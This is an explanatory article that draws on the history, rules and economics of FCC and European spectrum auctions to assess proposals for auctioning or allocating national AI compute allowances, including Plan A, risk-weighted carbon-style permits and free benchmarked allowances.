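# Spectrum auctions as a precedent for auctioning national AI compute allowances

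## What is a spectrum auction, and what would a national compute allowance be?

In a spectrum auction, a government sells the highest bidders the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies. The buyers are mostly mobile phone companies, and some auctions have raised tens of billions of dollars each. A national compute allowance would be a limit, set by domestic law or international agreement, on the total computing power a country can use for artificial intelligence. No country had one in December 2026. A government that adopted one would have to divide a limited amount of computing power among a few very rich companies, most of which would want more than they got, and some people who have thought about this problem propose auctioning it.

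Spectrum is the best-documented case of governments selling a scarce input to a few rich technology firms, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) cited spectrum auctions and oil futures as successful moves to markets, and gave much of the credit for the auctions to Paul Milgrom of Stanford, a 2020 Nobel laureate in economics. But the article was about a private market in computing power, where companies can respond to a high price by building more. Under a national cap, the law fixes the quantity, so a high price only determines who goes without.

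### What the winner of a radio licence buys

A radio transmitter sends out an electromagnetic wave at a chosen frequency, and a receiver tuned to that frequency picks up whatever arrives there. When two nearby transmitters use the same frequency at the same time, the receiver gets the sum of both waves and may recover neither message unless one wave is much stronger than the other. Engineers call this interference. It doesn't use up the frequency, so when one transmitter stops, the receiver can pick up the other. But while both are transmitting, each disrupts the other's service, and neither operator has much reason to be the one who stops.

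Low-power devices such as Wi-Fi routers can share a band without individual licences because they avoid interference by keeping their signals short-range and taking turns. This is harder for a mobile network, whose masts reach for kilometres and whose customers expect calls to go through at once. So governments usually give one operator exclusive use of a band through a spectrum licence, which lets the holder transmit on stated frequencies in a stated area for a stated period. The licence often carries conditions, such as a limit on transmitting power or a duty to cover some share of the population by a certain date. The holder has to provide its own masts and equipment and find its own customers.

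A mast can carry more data over a wider band, measured in megahertz. An operator with a narrow band can still serve a crowded city by building more masts, each covering a smaller area and reusing the same frequencies. A good part of what an operator will pay for another ten megahertz is therefore the cost of the extra masts it avoids building.

In a simple hypothetical auction, a regulator has one licence to sell, for one region, and two firms want it. One is an incumbent, a mobile operator that already serves the region. The other is an entrant, a cable company that has no mobile network and is trying to get into the market. The regulator announces a reserve price of €40 million, the lowest price at which it will sell. If neither firm offers that much, the licence goes unsold.

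In an ascending auction, the price rises in open rounds. The cable company drops out at €60 million, and the operator wins at about that price even if it would have paid €80 million. In a sealed-bid auction, each firm submits a final offer without seeing the other's, so the operator has to guess how much to bid. It might bid €70 million and pay €10 million more than it needed to, or bid €55 million to save money and lose to a cable company that bid €58 million.

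Part of the licence's worth is private value, which differs from bidder to bidder. For example, the operator's masts may already work on these frequencies, saving it €20 million that the cable company would have to spend. Another part is common value, which is the same for every bidder but uncertain when they bid. It might depend on how much people in the region will pay for mobile data in ten years. Each firm has only an estimate of that amount, and in an open auction each can learn something from how long the other keeps bidding.

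### What a cap on compute would limit

*Compute* is the industry term for the computing power used to train, study or run AI systems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats it as an umbrella term whose meaning depends on context, which is awkward in a statute. A regulator could count chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations, and the choice determines what a cap restricts. A cap on installed chips limits everything a country's firms do with AI at any one moment, but lets each firm choose between training new models and serving customers with old ones. A cap on the operations used in training does not limit how much computing power firms use to serve customers.

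*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that training a state-of-the-art model takes close to 10^27 arithmetic operations. It estimates that OpenAI also uses roughly 10^27 operations a year to answer queries, based on about 8 × 10^14 operations for an average query and 2.5 billion queries a day. These figures are from January 2026 and have surely grown since, but they show why a cap on training and a cap on use are different policies.

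Whatever unit it uses, the cap sets a national total but not each firm's share. Suppose the total is 100 units and four laboratories want 50 each. The government could issue compute permits, each giving a firm the right to use or install a stated amount. It could hand them out in proportion to what firms used before. It could also choose the most deserving applicants or draw lots, as governments once did with radio licences, or it could sell the permits. However permits are allocated, they are worth money as soon as the cap binds, because some firm would pay to have more. Economists call that value a scarcity rent. If the government gives permits away, the firms that receive them keep the rent, and if it sells them in a competitive auction, most of the rent goes to the treasury.

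### Plan A: permits to the highest bidder

The most ambitious scheme comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that recommends a path called Plan A. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was widely read and ended badly for humanity. When the group announced *AI 2040* in July 2026, it called Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to the summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

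In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, which delays its arrival until 2040. Other countries with major AI programmes or a role in chipmaking join the agreement. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check compliance, and there is no global regulator. The agreement therefore sets a total compute allowance for each country, and each government has to decide how to divide it.

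Plan A uses a market to do that. Countries confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones, cap their total production of robots and compute, and sell permits to build either one. The permits go "to the highest bidder and can be freely traded", and the state distributes the revenue to the population as a Citizen's Dividend. In the scenario, the US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that Bornstein and Bedi valued at $30,000, and counting in H100-equivalents lets a regulator add up chips of different power. By then, robots and compute are so scarce that a permit for one robot costs on the order of $200,000.

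Eighty million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy now produces in a year. Divided among some 345 million people, that is about $46,000 each, close to the scenario's $45,000 dividend for 2032. The match may be a coincidence, since compute permits would also bring in money and the state would not sell the whole stock of robot permits in one year. Still, it gives a sense of how much Plan A would need to raise from permit sales, whereas no spectrum auction has ever had to fund an income for a whole country.

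Accounts of Plan A differ on how fast the cap would rise. The scenario itself limits total robot and compute production to "only" fourfold growth a year, while the 80,000 Hours summary describes nations using compute cap-and-trade to hold growth to one doubling a year. Over three years, the first limit allows a 64-fold increase and the second an eightfold one. The doubling appears in a sentence about economic growth, so it may refer to output rather than chips. The same summary also describes the AI population doubling once or twice a year, and two doublings would match the fourfold limit. The scenario's text is the better source for the figure. The rate matters to a seller of permits because it determines how many new permits need owners each year. If the permitted stock quadruples, three-quarters of it is new, compared with half if it doubles.

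Under Plan A, the cap might also extend to ordinary consumer hardware, since someone could use it to assemble a secret AI project. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of such hardware seemed on track to reach about twice its present level, the plan calls for considering cap-and-trade, a redesign that makes consumer chips useless for AI training, or both.

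*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyses the permit sale as a tax on capital combined with a basic income that rises and falls with the revenue. The same narrow group would still own the chips and robots, and only the proceeds would be shared more widely. Its one advantage over an ordinary capital tax, according to the paper, is that firms pay before they build and so have less room to evade. The paper focuses on inequality and deliberately leaves market structure and monopoly power open. It therefore offers no guidance on whether a handful of bidders would pay close to a competitive price, on which the basic income depends.

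Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, attacked the plan on broader grounds. He said its caps would create "state-administered scarcity rents" in the hands of an elite, and he doubted that permit revenue could fund the $1 million a year per American that he took the plan to promise for 2035. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan has no central planner, would bring more companies to the frontier, and would let the public inspect the evidence behind a regulator's decisions. Krier has a point about the rents, but it applies to any binding cap. If a government gave the permits away, it would create the same rents and let the companies keep them.

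### Christoph: permits with a risk weight

Joel Christoph proposed a narrower scheme in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. He models it on the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005 with too many permits and a price crash. The emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. He argues that compute suits a similar market because cloud companies already meter and bill it by the chip-hour, whereas rules about what a model can do require judgment.

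Christoph would cap only high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs count, using compute thresholds and related signs of capability, and set a total for a given period. Developers would then need permits, which they could trade. Unusually, the scheme includes a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits a developer needs for the same amount of compute, based on independent evaluations of its safeguards. As an illustration, a careful developer might need 80 permits for a run of 100 units and a careless one 150, so spending on safety would reduce a developer's permit bill. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules. The auction revenue would pay for audit capacity, evaluation infrastructure and safety-related public goods in countries that lack them, whereas Plan A would send a cheque to every citizen.

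He acknowledges that developers could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the threshold, and that the monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. The multiplier also makes total compute harder to control. If every developer qualified for a weight of 0.8, the same stock of permits would cover 25 percent more compute. The regulator can fix both the number of permits and the amount of compute only if the weights average out to one. A country with an obligation to other countries to keep to a fixed compute total would have to correct for this.

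### Bornstein and Bedi: free allowances

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap because they worry about the electricity AI consumes and the disadvantage faced by universities and small firms. The cap covers inference, the running of trained models for customers, but not training, because they fear that limiting training would harm research. They would give the allowances away rather than sell them. They argue that companies that had to buy allowances would move to countries without the scheme, a danger they call AI leakage after carbon leakage, the similar concern in climate regulation.

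Their allowances are units of electrical power, such as one megawatt. They describe two ways to allocate allowances for free. *Grandfathering* gives each firm a fraction of what it used in some past period. *Benchmarking*, which they prefer, sets a firm's allowance at A = O × B × C, where O is the number of operations the firm performs, B is a standard for how much power an operation should take, and C is an adjustment the regulator can use to reward clean energy or punish, say, monopolistic conduct. A firm that computes more efficiently than the standard can sell its spare allowances.

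They support the scheme with a small model. Each operation costs a firm *a*, and each extra operation benefits it less than the last. Without the scheme, the firm performs x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where k describes how quickly extra computation improves its results. When it can buy or sell permission to compute at a price *b* per operation, it performs x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always fewer.

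The second formula doesn't include the number of allowances the firm received at the start, so that number affects the firm's finances but not how much it computes. If k = 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, the firm's use drops from 10 units to about 7. It then sells about 3 allowances if the government gave it 10 for free, or buys about 7 if the government gave it none.

If real laboratories behaved this way, the choice between auctioning permits and giving them away would be only about money, because the same users would end up with the permits through trade either way. But the model assumes that every firm takes the permit price as given and cares only about its own results. Neither assumption fits well when four or five laboratories buy most of the permits and compete for the same customers. One of them could move the price by holding back, or could gain from a rival's shortage.

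The model's proof also treats a firm's allowance as fixed, but under benchmarking the allowance depends on how much the firm computes. A firm that expects next year's allowance to rise with this year's use has a reason to use more compute. And because O has no ceiling, the national total stays limited only if the regulator keeps tightening B. That may be acceptable if the scheme is meant to promote efficiency, but not if the country has promised others a fixed amount.

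### Where policy stood in December 2026

None of these schemes was law or close to it. The political push in 2026 was to slow AI development in general, which advocates mostly called *pacing*. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, though not asking for a cap on compute.

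A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) offered four options for a purely domestic policy in *How to pace the US frontier*. The post in part reversed the order of Plan A, which puts the international deal first. Kokotajlo too now thinks the United States should regulate at home and then invite China to match it. The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The second sets minimum shares of a company's compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published code and results, leaving 5 percent for everything else. The third would let companies automate their research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The fourth and hardest would have outside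 assessors estimate the danger and hold each company below a maximum, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month.

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but proposals for one continued. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a two-step version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would first log every job on their chips and publish audited figures for how they divide their compute. They would then limit research that makes models more capable to a set share of the total. In the paper's example disclosure, such research uses 64 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway phase in which AI improves AI, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

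These domestic limits apply within each company, so there is no national total to divide and no reason to hold an auction. They still give the largest allowance to the company that already has the most chips. Under a 15 percent rule, a firm with a million chips can use 150,000 for capability research, while a firm with 100,000 chips can use 15,000. This is close to the grandfathering that Bornstein and Bedi describe, except that it is based on a firm's present holdings instead of its past use. The rule also doesn't cap the total, so the first firm can double its research allowance by buying another million chips. A government that wanted to cap the total would need to set a national number, and would then have to choose among the methods that Plan A, Christoph, and Bornstein and Bedi disagree about.

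## Why did governments auction spectrum instead of choosing the winners?

For most of the twentieth century, governments gave radio licences away. The United States assigned them first come, first served, then through hearings, then by lottery, and turned to auctions only after all three methods had worked badly.

### Hearings and lotteries

In 1926 a court ruled that the American Secretary of Commerce had no legal power to restrict radio licences, and stations were soon interfering with each other's signals. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which tied licensing to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied that test from 1934. When two applicants wanted the same licence, it held a comparative hearing, in which each argued that it would serve the public better and other parties could give evidence for or against them.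 *Where Do We Go From Here* (Bazelon, Beider and Moore, 1997), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, observed that the standard gave no way to choose between applicants of equal merit. Critics thought the FCC often decided on trivial differences or political favour.

Hearings were also slow and expensive. They took more than two years for cellular telephone licences in the 30 largest markets. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001), an FCC staff paper, described the money applicants spent on lawyers, engineers and lobbying as largely wasted from society's point of view, since it improved one applicant's chances without producing any service. Political connections could also help an applicant. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) describes how Lyndon Johnson, then a Texas congressman, cultivated the FCC's chairman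 and staff while his wife acquired broadcasting stations at low prices.

Congress authorised lotteries in 1982 on the theory that any applicant who met the minimum requirements would do, so the FCC might as well pick one quickly. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. Thirty licences in the markets ranked 91 to 120 drew more than 5,000 applications, or about 170 each. Paul Milgrom recalled in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) that a flight attendant or a dentist could enter on the same terms as a phone company. Many winners sold their licences to companies that wanted to build networks, and some made tens of millions of dollars. Phone companies were already paying for spectrum, but the money went to lottery winners instead of the treasury.

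Not every lottery draw produced an operator. RCR Wireless reported on a lawsuit over seven licences, worth an estimated $148 million, from a 1988 lottery. The plaintiffs alleged that the FCC had failed to draw again after disqualifying a winner, and had left the licences' status unresolved for years.

### Coase's proposal and the 1993 law

In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, suggested selling frequencies. The economist Ronald Coase developed the argument in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). The Supreme Court had reasoned in 1943 that the government had to control the airwaves because only a limited number of stations could operate without interfering with one another. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are also scarce, and that prices allocate them without a government commission. He asked why the FCC should decide whether a frequency went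 to the police, a taxi service, an oil company or a film studio, in a passage quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023).

Coase treated what a licence allows and who holds it as separate questions. The government could define rights that limited interference and then sell them, and holders could rearrange those rights among themselves. For example, a station that suffered interference could pay its neighbour to reduce power, or two users could agree to share a frequency at different hours. Coase answered the objection that nobody could define such rights well enough to sell them by pointing out that stations were already being sold with their licences.

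When the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling spectrum rights at an FCC hearing, the first question was whether this was "all a big joke". The Rand Corporation, a think tank, commissioned a detailed plan from him and two colleagues in 1962, then suppressed it after a warning about its political implications. Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist who later led its planning for auctions, told the Technology Policy Institute that broadcasters were the main industry opponents. They worried less about having to bid for their own frequencies than about Congress getting used to charging for spectrum. Hazlett and colleagues add that free licences suited politicians, who could informally pressure the stations that held them.

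Budget pressure and the growing value of mobile phones led Congress to authorise spectrum auctions in August 1993, though it left broadcasters out. A 1990 law required Congress to match new spending with new revenue, and *An Insider's View of FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Kwerel and Rosston, 2000) attributes the change to that kind of budget pressure and to the rising value of spectrum for uses other than broadcasting. *The Greatest Auction in History* (McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie) lists the goals Congress set: efficient and intensive use of spectrum, rapid deployment of new technology, competition through a wide spread of licences, and recovery of part of the spectrum's value for the public. The law told the FCC to make sure that small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or minorities had a chance. It also barred the agency from considering revenue when deciding which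 service should use a band.

The FCC's first auction opened on 25 July 1994 with ten nationwide licences for advanced paging. High bids passed $100 million in the first round, and the total came to $617 million. The paging service never became profitable, because mobile phones soon displaced it. But the auction method worked, and by 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. New Zealand had already adopted spectrum auctions in 1989, and India in 1991.

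### Does the highest bidder make the best use of a licence?

The best-known defence of auctions is Binmore and Klemperer's *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2002). They led the academic team that advised the British government on its 2000 sale of third-generation (3G) mobile phone licences, which raised £22.5 billion. Their main argument is that an auction reveals information a committee can't get from reading business plans, because companies must back their plans with their own money. For example, advisers had told the government that one of the three smaller licences was worth slightly less than the other two, but the bidding showed otherwise.

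The economist John Kay (2000), in *cloud cuckoo lands costly logic*, thought this faith in the market naive. He argued that if conquering kings had auctioned land to their barons, they would have learned which baron made the most extravagant promises of revenue, but not which one knew how to farm. This objection is serious when nobody knows what a licence will earn, since the highest bidder may just be the most optimistic.

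The early American results mostly support Binmore and Klemperer. In the first big sale of mobile licences, the three largest winners each achieved nearly national coverage, counting what they already owned. Bazelon and colleagues also found that few winners had resold their licences by 1997, which suggests that most licences had gone to companies that valued them highly. But in a later sale, one San Francisco licence sold for 30 percent more than a near-identical one. In Los Angeles, a licence reserved for small businesses and other favoured groups sold for $4 million, while two others of the same bandwidth sold for more than $30 million each. Such large price differences are unlikely in a smoothly working market, and the study's best explanation is that too few companies were bidding.

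The first allocation of licences seems to matter even when resale is legal, contrary to what Bornstein and Bedi's model implies. The cellular lotteries come close to a test of this and provide some of the best evidence. Licences did move from dentists to phone companies, but twelve years later, according to McAfee and colleagues, ownership was still a patchwork, and customers could not always use their phones in another company's area. A company that needed many adjoining licences had to bargain with each owner, and the last one could hold out for a very high price. The first allocation may matter less for compute permits, because one unit is much like another and a buyer could go to a different seller.

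### Speed and transparency

The FCC reported that comparative hearings took an average of 720 days, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. The averages cover different kinds of licence from different decades, and they measure only the time from application to award, as RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* explains. They leave out the time a government spends deciding what to sell and under which rules.

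Europe's experience makes the claim look weaker still. Several governments there chose their 3G operators by comparing written applications, a method known in the industry as a beauty contest. Finland had picked its four winners by March 1999, according to the ITU's *Allocation of 3G mobile licences in selected countries worldwide*. Britain had asked for help with its auction in the autumn of 1997 and didn't finish it until April 2000. So the American figures show that quasi-judicial hearings were slow, but they don't show that officials always choose more slowly than bidders.

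Transparency is a better argument for auctions. Anyone can check that the highest bid won, but a losing applicant in a beauty contest has to trust the committee's judgment. The Spanish and Swedish 3G contests both led to litigation, while several losing bidders in Britain's auction complimented the government on its process.

Companies still lobby when spectrum is auctioned, but they do it before the sale, while officials are writing the rules. MCI, the only major American phone company with no spectrum, pressed for a single national licence, which would have suited it better than rivals that already held licences in parts of the country. In Britain, one major bidder hired two Nobel laureates to find arguments against a design intended to attract newcomers. Officials decide what a band is for even earlier. Scott Wallsten, who moderated the Technology Policy Institute discussion, described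 that decision as still a beauty contest, with every party lobbying for its preferred use. Bazelon and colleagues concluded that which frequencies are sold, how they are divided and who may bid affect efficiency more than the type of auction does. For compute, the equivalent choices would be the size of the cap and what counts towards it.

### Is auction money cheaper than tax money?

Taxes cost an economy more than they raise, because people change their behaviour to avoid them. Someone who faces a higher income tax may work less, for example, and nobody gains from the lost work. Economists call this a deadweight loss. Binmore and Klemperer give 33 cents per extra dollar of tax as a typical estimate for the United States, and cite one by Martin Feldstein as high as $2. A single payment for spectrum should cause no such loss, because the amount of spectrum is the same whatever the buyer pays.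 This holds only if the fee doesn't raise phone bills or reduce investment, an assumption that the telecom crisis tested.

Hazlett and colleagues calculate that, at 33 cents per dollar, the $52.6 billion raised by American auctions spared the economy about $17 billion in losses. The same rate applied to Britain's £22.5 billion gives about £7.4 billion. By contrast, the companies that won Britain's previous generation of mobile licences in a beauty contest had originally paid around £40,000.

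However, a government that gets used to auction revenue may be tempted to restrict the supply of spectrum to raise its price. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) tried to measure the harm this would do in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*. They used quarterly data from 28 countries between 1999 and 2003 to estimate how the price of a mobile call depended on the amount of spectrum in use and on market concentration. Calls were cheaper where operators had more spectrum and where the market was more competitive. Hazlett and Muñoz then simulated what would happen if governments changed the amount of spectrum or the level of competition.

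In 2001, Belgium and Greece set reserve prices that raised about €45 per person, but each left a fourth licence, for about 35 MHz of spectrum, unsold. Klemperer had praised both governments for the revenue. Hazlett and Muñoz found that leaving the spectrum idle probably cost more than the extra revenue was worth. They also estimated that American mobile customers got at least $150 billion a year in value beyond what they paid (consumer surplus). The FCC had raised about a third of that from all the licences it had ever sold.

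The simulation assumes that a given change in spectrum has the same proportional effect everywhere, which by the paper's own account could not be tested with so few countries. It also assumes that a newcomer or the existing operators would be willing to use the fourth licence. Still, the gap between the customers' gain and the treasury's is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong. The tax argument supports charging for whatever spectrum a government releases, but it is a poor reason to release less.

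### What happened in the beauty contests

Beauty contests are appealing because officials can weigh things that a bid leaves out, such as service in remote areas, and the winners keep their money for building networks. Of the 25 countries in the ITU table, 13 held auctions, nine held beauty contests and three used a mixture.

Sweden awarded four licences by beauty contest in December 2000 for a total of $44.1 million. Telia, the former state monopoly and the country's biggest mobile operator, did not win one. The winners had promised to cover almost the entire population by the end of 2003, but they missed the deadline. Kay's complaint about extravagant promises therefore applies at least as well to beauty contests, where applicants pay nothing at the time they make a promise. Binmore and Klemperer ask how a government could hold a winner to a pledge about prices for services that nobody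 has invented yet, or punish one for not being creative enough.

France held a contest for licences at a fixed price, which it set too high. It offered four licences at $4.52 billion each, and only two companies applied. After awarding those two licences in July 2001, the government cut the fee to $553 million plus 1 percent of revenue, reducing the fixed part by 88 percent. It then had to offer the other two licences again. An auction would have reduced officials' need to guess the market value, but not eliminated it. When there are more licences than bidders, nobody needs to bid above the reserve price, so the government would still have had to set a sensible one.

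Charging can also benefit the country that issues the licence. Telefónica's consortium paid more than $7 billion for a German licence and almost nothing for its Spanish one. Binmore and Klemperer point out that even if the German fee reduced the company's investment, some of the reduction would happen in other countries, while Germany kept all the money. A free licence therefore partly subsidises the company's activities abroad.

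### Profit is not the same as public benefit

The main objection in principle to auctions is that a bid measures how much profit a company expects, not how much good it will do. Myers (2023), who worked on spectrum auctions for many years at the British regulator Ofcom, distinguishes the two in *Spectrum Auctions*. He defines an auction as efficient if the licences go to the bidders who value them most, and an allocation as efficient if it maximises value to society.

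The bidder willing to pay the most for a licence may not be the one whose winning would benefit society most. Suppose an operator would pay up to €80 million for a regional licence, including the profit it would lose if a cable company entered the market. The cable company would pay €60 million, and its entry would save customers €100 million. The operator wins the auction because the customers' savings don't appear in anyone's bid. If the cable company had won, it would have gained €60 million and customers €100 million, while the operator would have lost €80 million, leaving the region €80 million better off overall. Binmore and Klemperer make a similar point about letting bidders decide how many licences there should be, since phone users have no say in the auction that shapes their market.

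The usual reply, which goes back to Coase, is that a government can write its public aims into the licence and then sell it. Kwerel and Strack note that the terms can be the same whether the licence is awarded by hearing, lottery or auction. Britain required each 3G winner to build a network covering 80 percent of the population by 2007, and limited each bidder to one licence. Companies bid less for a licence with expensive duties, so the public still pays for the coverage through lower auction revenue.

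The reply is persuasive for duties that a regulator can state in advance and check later, such as coverage, but less so for vaguer aims. By 1997, small businesses and the other groups that Congress wanted to help made up 484 of the 608 winners in FCC auctions. But in the largest sale reserved for them, big companies could supply up to 85 percent of a bidder's equity, and NextWave, the biggest winner, had backing from Qualcomm and Sony. A duty to develop AI safely would be harder to define than either a small business or a coverage target, so the reply is less persuasive for a compute auction.

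### The lapse, the return and the German alternative

The FCC's authority to hold auctions has always been temporary, and Congress let it expire in 2023. One of the last auctions before the lapse, for 2.5 GHz licences, raised $428 million, which the press treated as a disappointment. Congress restored the authority in 2025, once again in a budget law. About a year later, the FCC announced plans to vote on selling 160 MHz now used by satellite operators and aviation. Analysts expected the sale to raise between $30 billion and $75 billion. R Street's *The Airwaves Are Going on Sale Again* criticised the debate for focusing on revenue again, arguing that the benefit to consumers from having more spectrum in use matters far more. Hazlett and Muñoz's results support that view.

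In March 2025, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, extended a group of expiring mobile licences by five years instead of auctioning the frequencies again. In return, operators have to provide at least 50 megabits per second across 99.5 percent of the country's area from 2030. This is close to American practice, since the FCC may auction only initial licences, not renewals.

Extending a licence protects networks that companies have already built and lets a government ask for coverage instead of cash. But nobody then finds out whether another company would have paid more or used the frequencies better. This was a problem for 1&1, Germany's newest network operator, which had none of the low frequencies that carry furthest. The regulator told the three older operators to negotiate with 1&1 over sharing theirs. For compute, the closest equivalent would be grandfathering with a few conditions,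 which would create a similar problem for any laboratory that arrived late.

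## How do FCC spectrum auctions work, and how did bidders exploit the rules?

The FCC sells most of its licences by simultaneous ascending auction. Many licences go on sale together, bidding runs in repeated rounds, and every licence stays open until nobody raises any bid. The agency used this format in all but two of its first 33 auctions, according to the handbook chapter *Spectrum Auctions* (2002) by Peter Cramton, an economist who has advised both governments and bidders. The format lets a company pursue several licences at once and change its plans as prices move. It also lets companies watch each other closely, and some learned to profit from that.

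### The rules, round by round

Suppose the FCC is selling five licences, each for 10 megahertz in a region of five million people. It measures the size of a licence by multiplying bandwidth by population, so each of these counts as 50 million MHz-pops. Two weeks before the auction, every company pays a refundable deposit. In the early mobile phone sales this was two cents per MHz-pop, or $1 million for each of these licences. A company that deposits $5 million may bid on all five at once, and one that deposits $2 million may bid on any two. This limit is called the company's eligibility. The deposit discourages bidders who are not serious and gives the FCC money to keep if a bidder backs out.

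After each round, the highest bid on a licence becomes its standing high bid. To beat it, a bidder must raise it by a minimum increment, usually between 5 and 20 percent. If the standing high bid is $20 million and the increment is 10 percent, the next bid must be at least $22 million. The FCC sets large increments while many companies are bidding and smaller ones later, so the auction moves quickly at first but the minimum bid doesn't jump past what companies are willing to pay at the end.

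Every company would rather see its rivals' bids before making its own, and if they all waited, prices would hardly move. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson proposed the activity rule to prevent this. A company is active on a licence if it holds the standing high bid or makes a new one. Early in the auction, it might have to be active on 60 percent of the licences it is eligible to bid for, then on 80 percent, and finally on all of them. If it falls short, its eligibility shrinks to its activity divided by the required percentage. Under the 60 percent requirement, a company eligible for five licences but active on only two would drop to 2/0.6, or 3.3 licences, rounded down here to three. In the final stage it would drop to two. A company cannot regain lost eligibility, though it typically gets five waivers in case of error.

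Because bidding on all licences closes at the same time, a company outbid in one region can switch to a similar licence elsewhere, even one that has had no bids for days. Bidders did not have this option in March 2000, when Switzerland sold three national licences for fixed wireless links one after another. The first two, of 28 MHz each, sold for 121 million and 134 million francs. The third was twice as wide but sold for only 55 million. The buyers of the first two had to guess the third's price when they bid, and could not undo their purchases once they knew it.

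A high bidder can withdraw its bid, but it owes the difference if the licence later sells for less. For example, a bidder that withdraws a $30 million bid owes $6 million if the licence sells for $24 million. Winners pay 20 percent within five business days of the auction's close and the rest when they receive the licence. The FCC relaxed the payment terms for small firms in one 1996 auction, and most of the large winners defaulted.

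### What the first sales achieved

Between July 1994 and July 1996 the FCC held nine auctions, which raised about $20 billion and assigned thousands of licences to hundreds of firms. In *The Efficiency of the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton (1998) judged that they had worked well. The evidence is indirect, because nobody outside a company can see what a licence is worth to it.

Similar licences sold for similar prices. In the first big mobile phone sale, the FCC offered two licences in each market, and in 42 of 48 markets their prices differed by less than one minimum bid increment. Bidders also assembled sensible combinations of licences. In a 1994 sale of regional paging licences, a company that wanted national coverage had to win five separate regions, preferably on the same frequencies. Four of the six bands sold as complete national sets.

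Cramton also cites the low rate of resale, which Bazelon and colleagues noted, as evidence that the right firms won. The main exception was the phone company GTE, which changed strategy and sold its licences for about what it had paid. The low resale rate is weaker evidence than the rest because resale often fails to correct a bad assignment, as Cramton argues from the cellular lotteries. There might have been little resale even if the wrong firms had won.

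### Exposure: winning half of what you need

Some licences are worth more together than apart. A company that wants to offer national service has little use for a Chicago licence without one for New York. If it can bid only on individual licences, it risks paying a high price for some and then losing the others, which economists call the exposure problem.

Cramton uses two adjacent parking spaces to illustrate the risk of bidding on items that are worth more together. One driver has a car and a trailer, so both spaces together are worth $100 to her and one alone is worth nothing. A second driver has only a car and would pay $75 for either space. The first driver should get both, since $100 is more than $75. But the second driver will bid up to $75 on whichever space is cheaper, so the first driver would have to pay about $150 for the pair. If she stops bidding partway, she may have to buy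 one space she can't use. Her best choice is not to bid, and the second driver gets a space for the minimum price.

Package bidding removes this risk. The first driver could offer $76 for both spaces or nothing, and she would win. But package bids can also defeat a better combination of small bidders, which is known as the threshold problem. Suppose a third driver would pay $40 for a space. He and the second driver now value the spaces at $115 in total, so they should win. Each has bid $35 when the first driver offers $90 for the pair. They need another $20 between them to match her, and each hopes the other will provide it. The third driver can add only $5, so if the second waits too long for him, the first driver wins.

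Package bids are also difficult in practice because 12 licences make 4,095 possible packages, and a typical sale has hundreds of licences. The FCC decided against package bids in its early auctions. In 2000 it drafted rules for a 12-licence sale that would have let each company choose up to 12 packages to bid on. When it sold a large block of those frequencies in 2008, it allowed only a few fixed packages.

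### The 2006 sale

The FCC's 2006 sale of Advanced Wireless Service licences shows how exposure affects real bidders. It offered 1,122 licences covering 90 MHz nationwide and raised $13.9 billion. Most of the big buyers were existing mobile operators, but two groups wanted to build national networks from scratch. These were SpectrumCo, a consortium of cable television companies, and Wireless DBS, which belonged to two satellite television companies. In *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009) describe how SpectrumCo bought nearly national coverage for about a third less than its competitors paid. They advised SpectrumCo, so they had a stake in crediting the strategy, though they acknowledge that luck contributed.

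A newcomer in this position wants to learn as early as possible whether it can afford the whole set. Bulow and colleagues give an example in which a bidder would pay 10 for licences A and B together and nothing for either alone. It expects A to cost between 0 and 10 and B between 0 and 6, with every price in each range equally likely. If B sells first, the bidder's best strategy is to stop bidding at 5, for an expected profit of 2.08. If A sells first, its best strategy is to stop at 7, for an expected profit of 2.45. The bidder does better when the more uncertain price is settled first, because less uncertainty remains when it commits its money.

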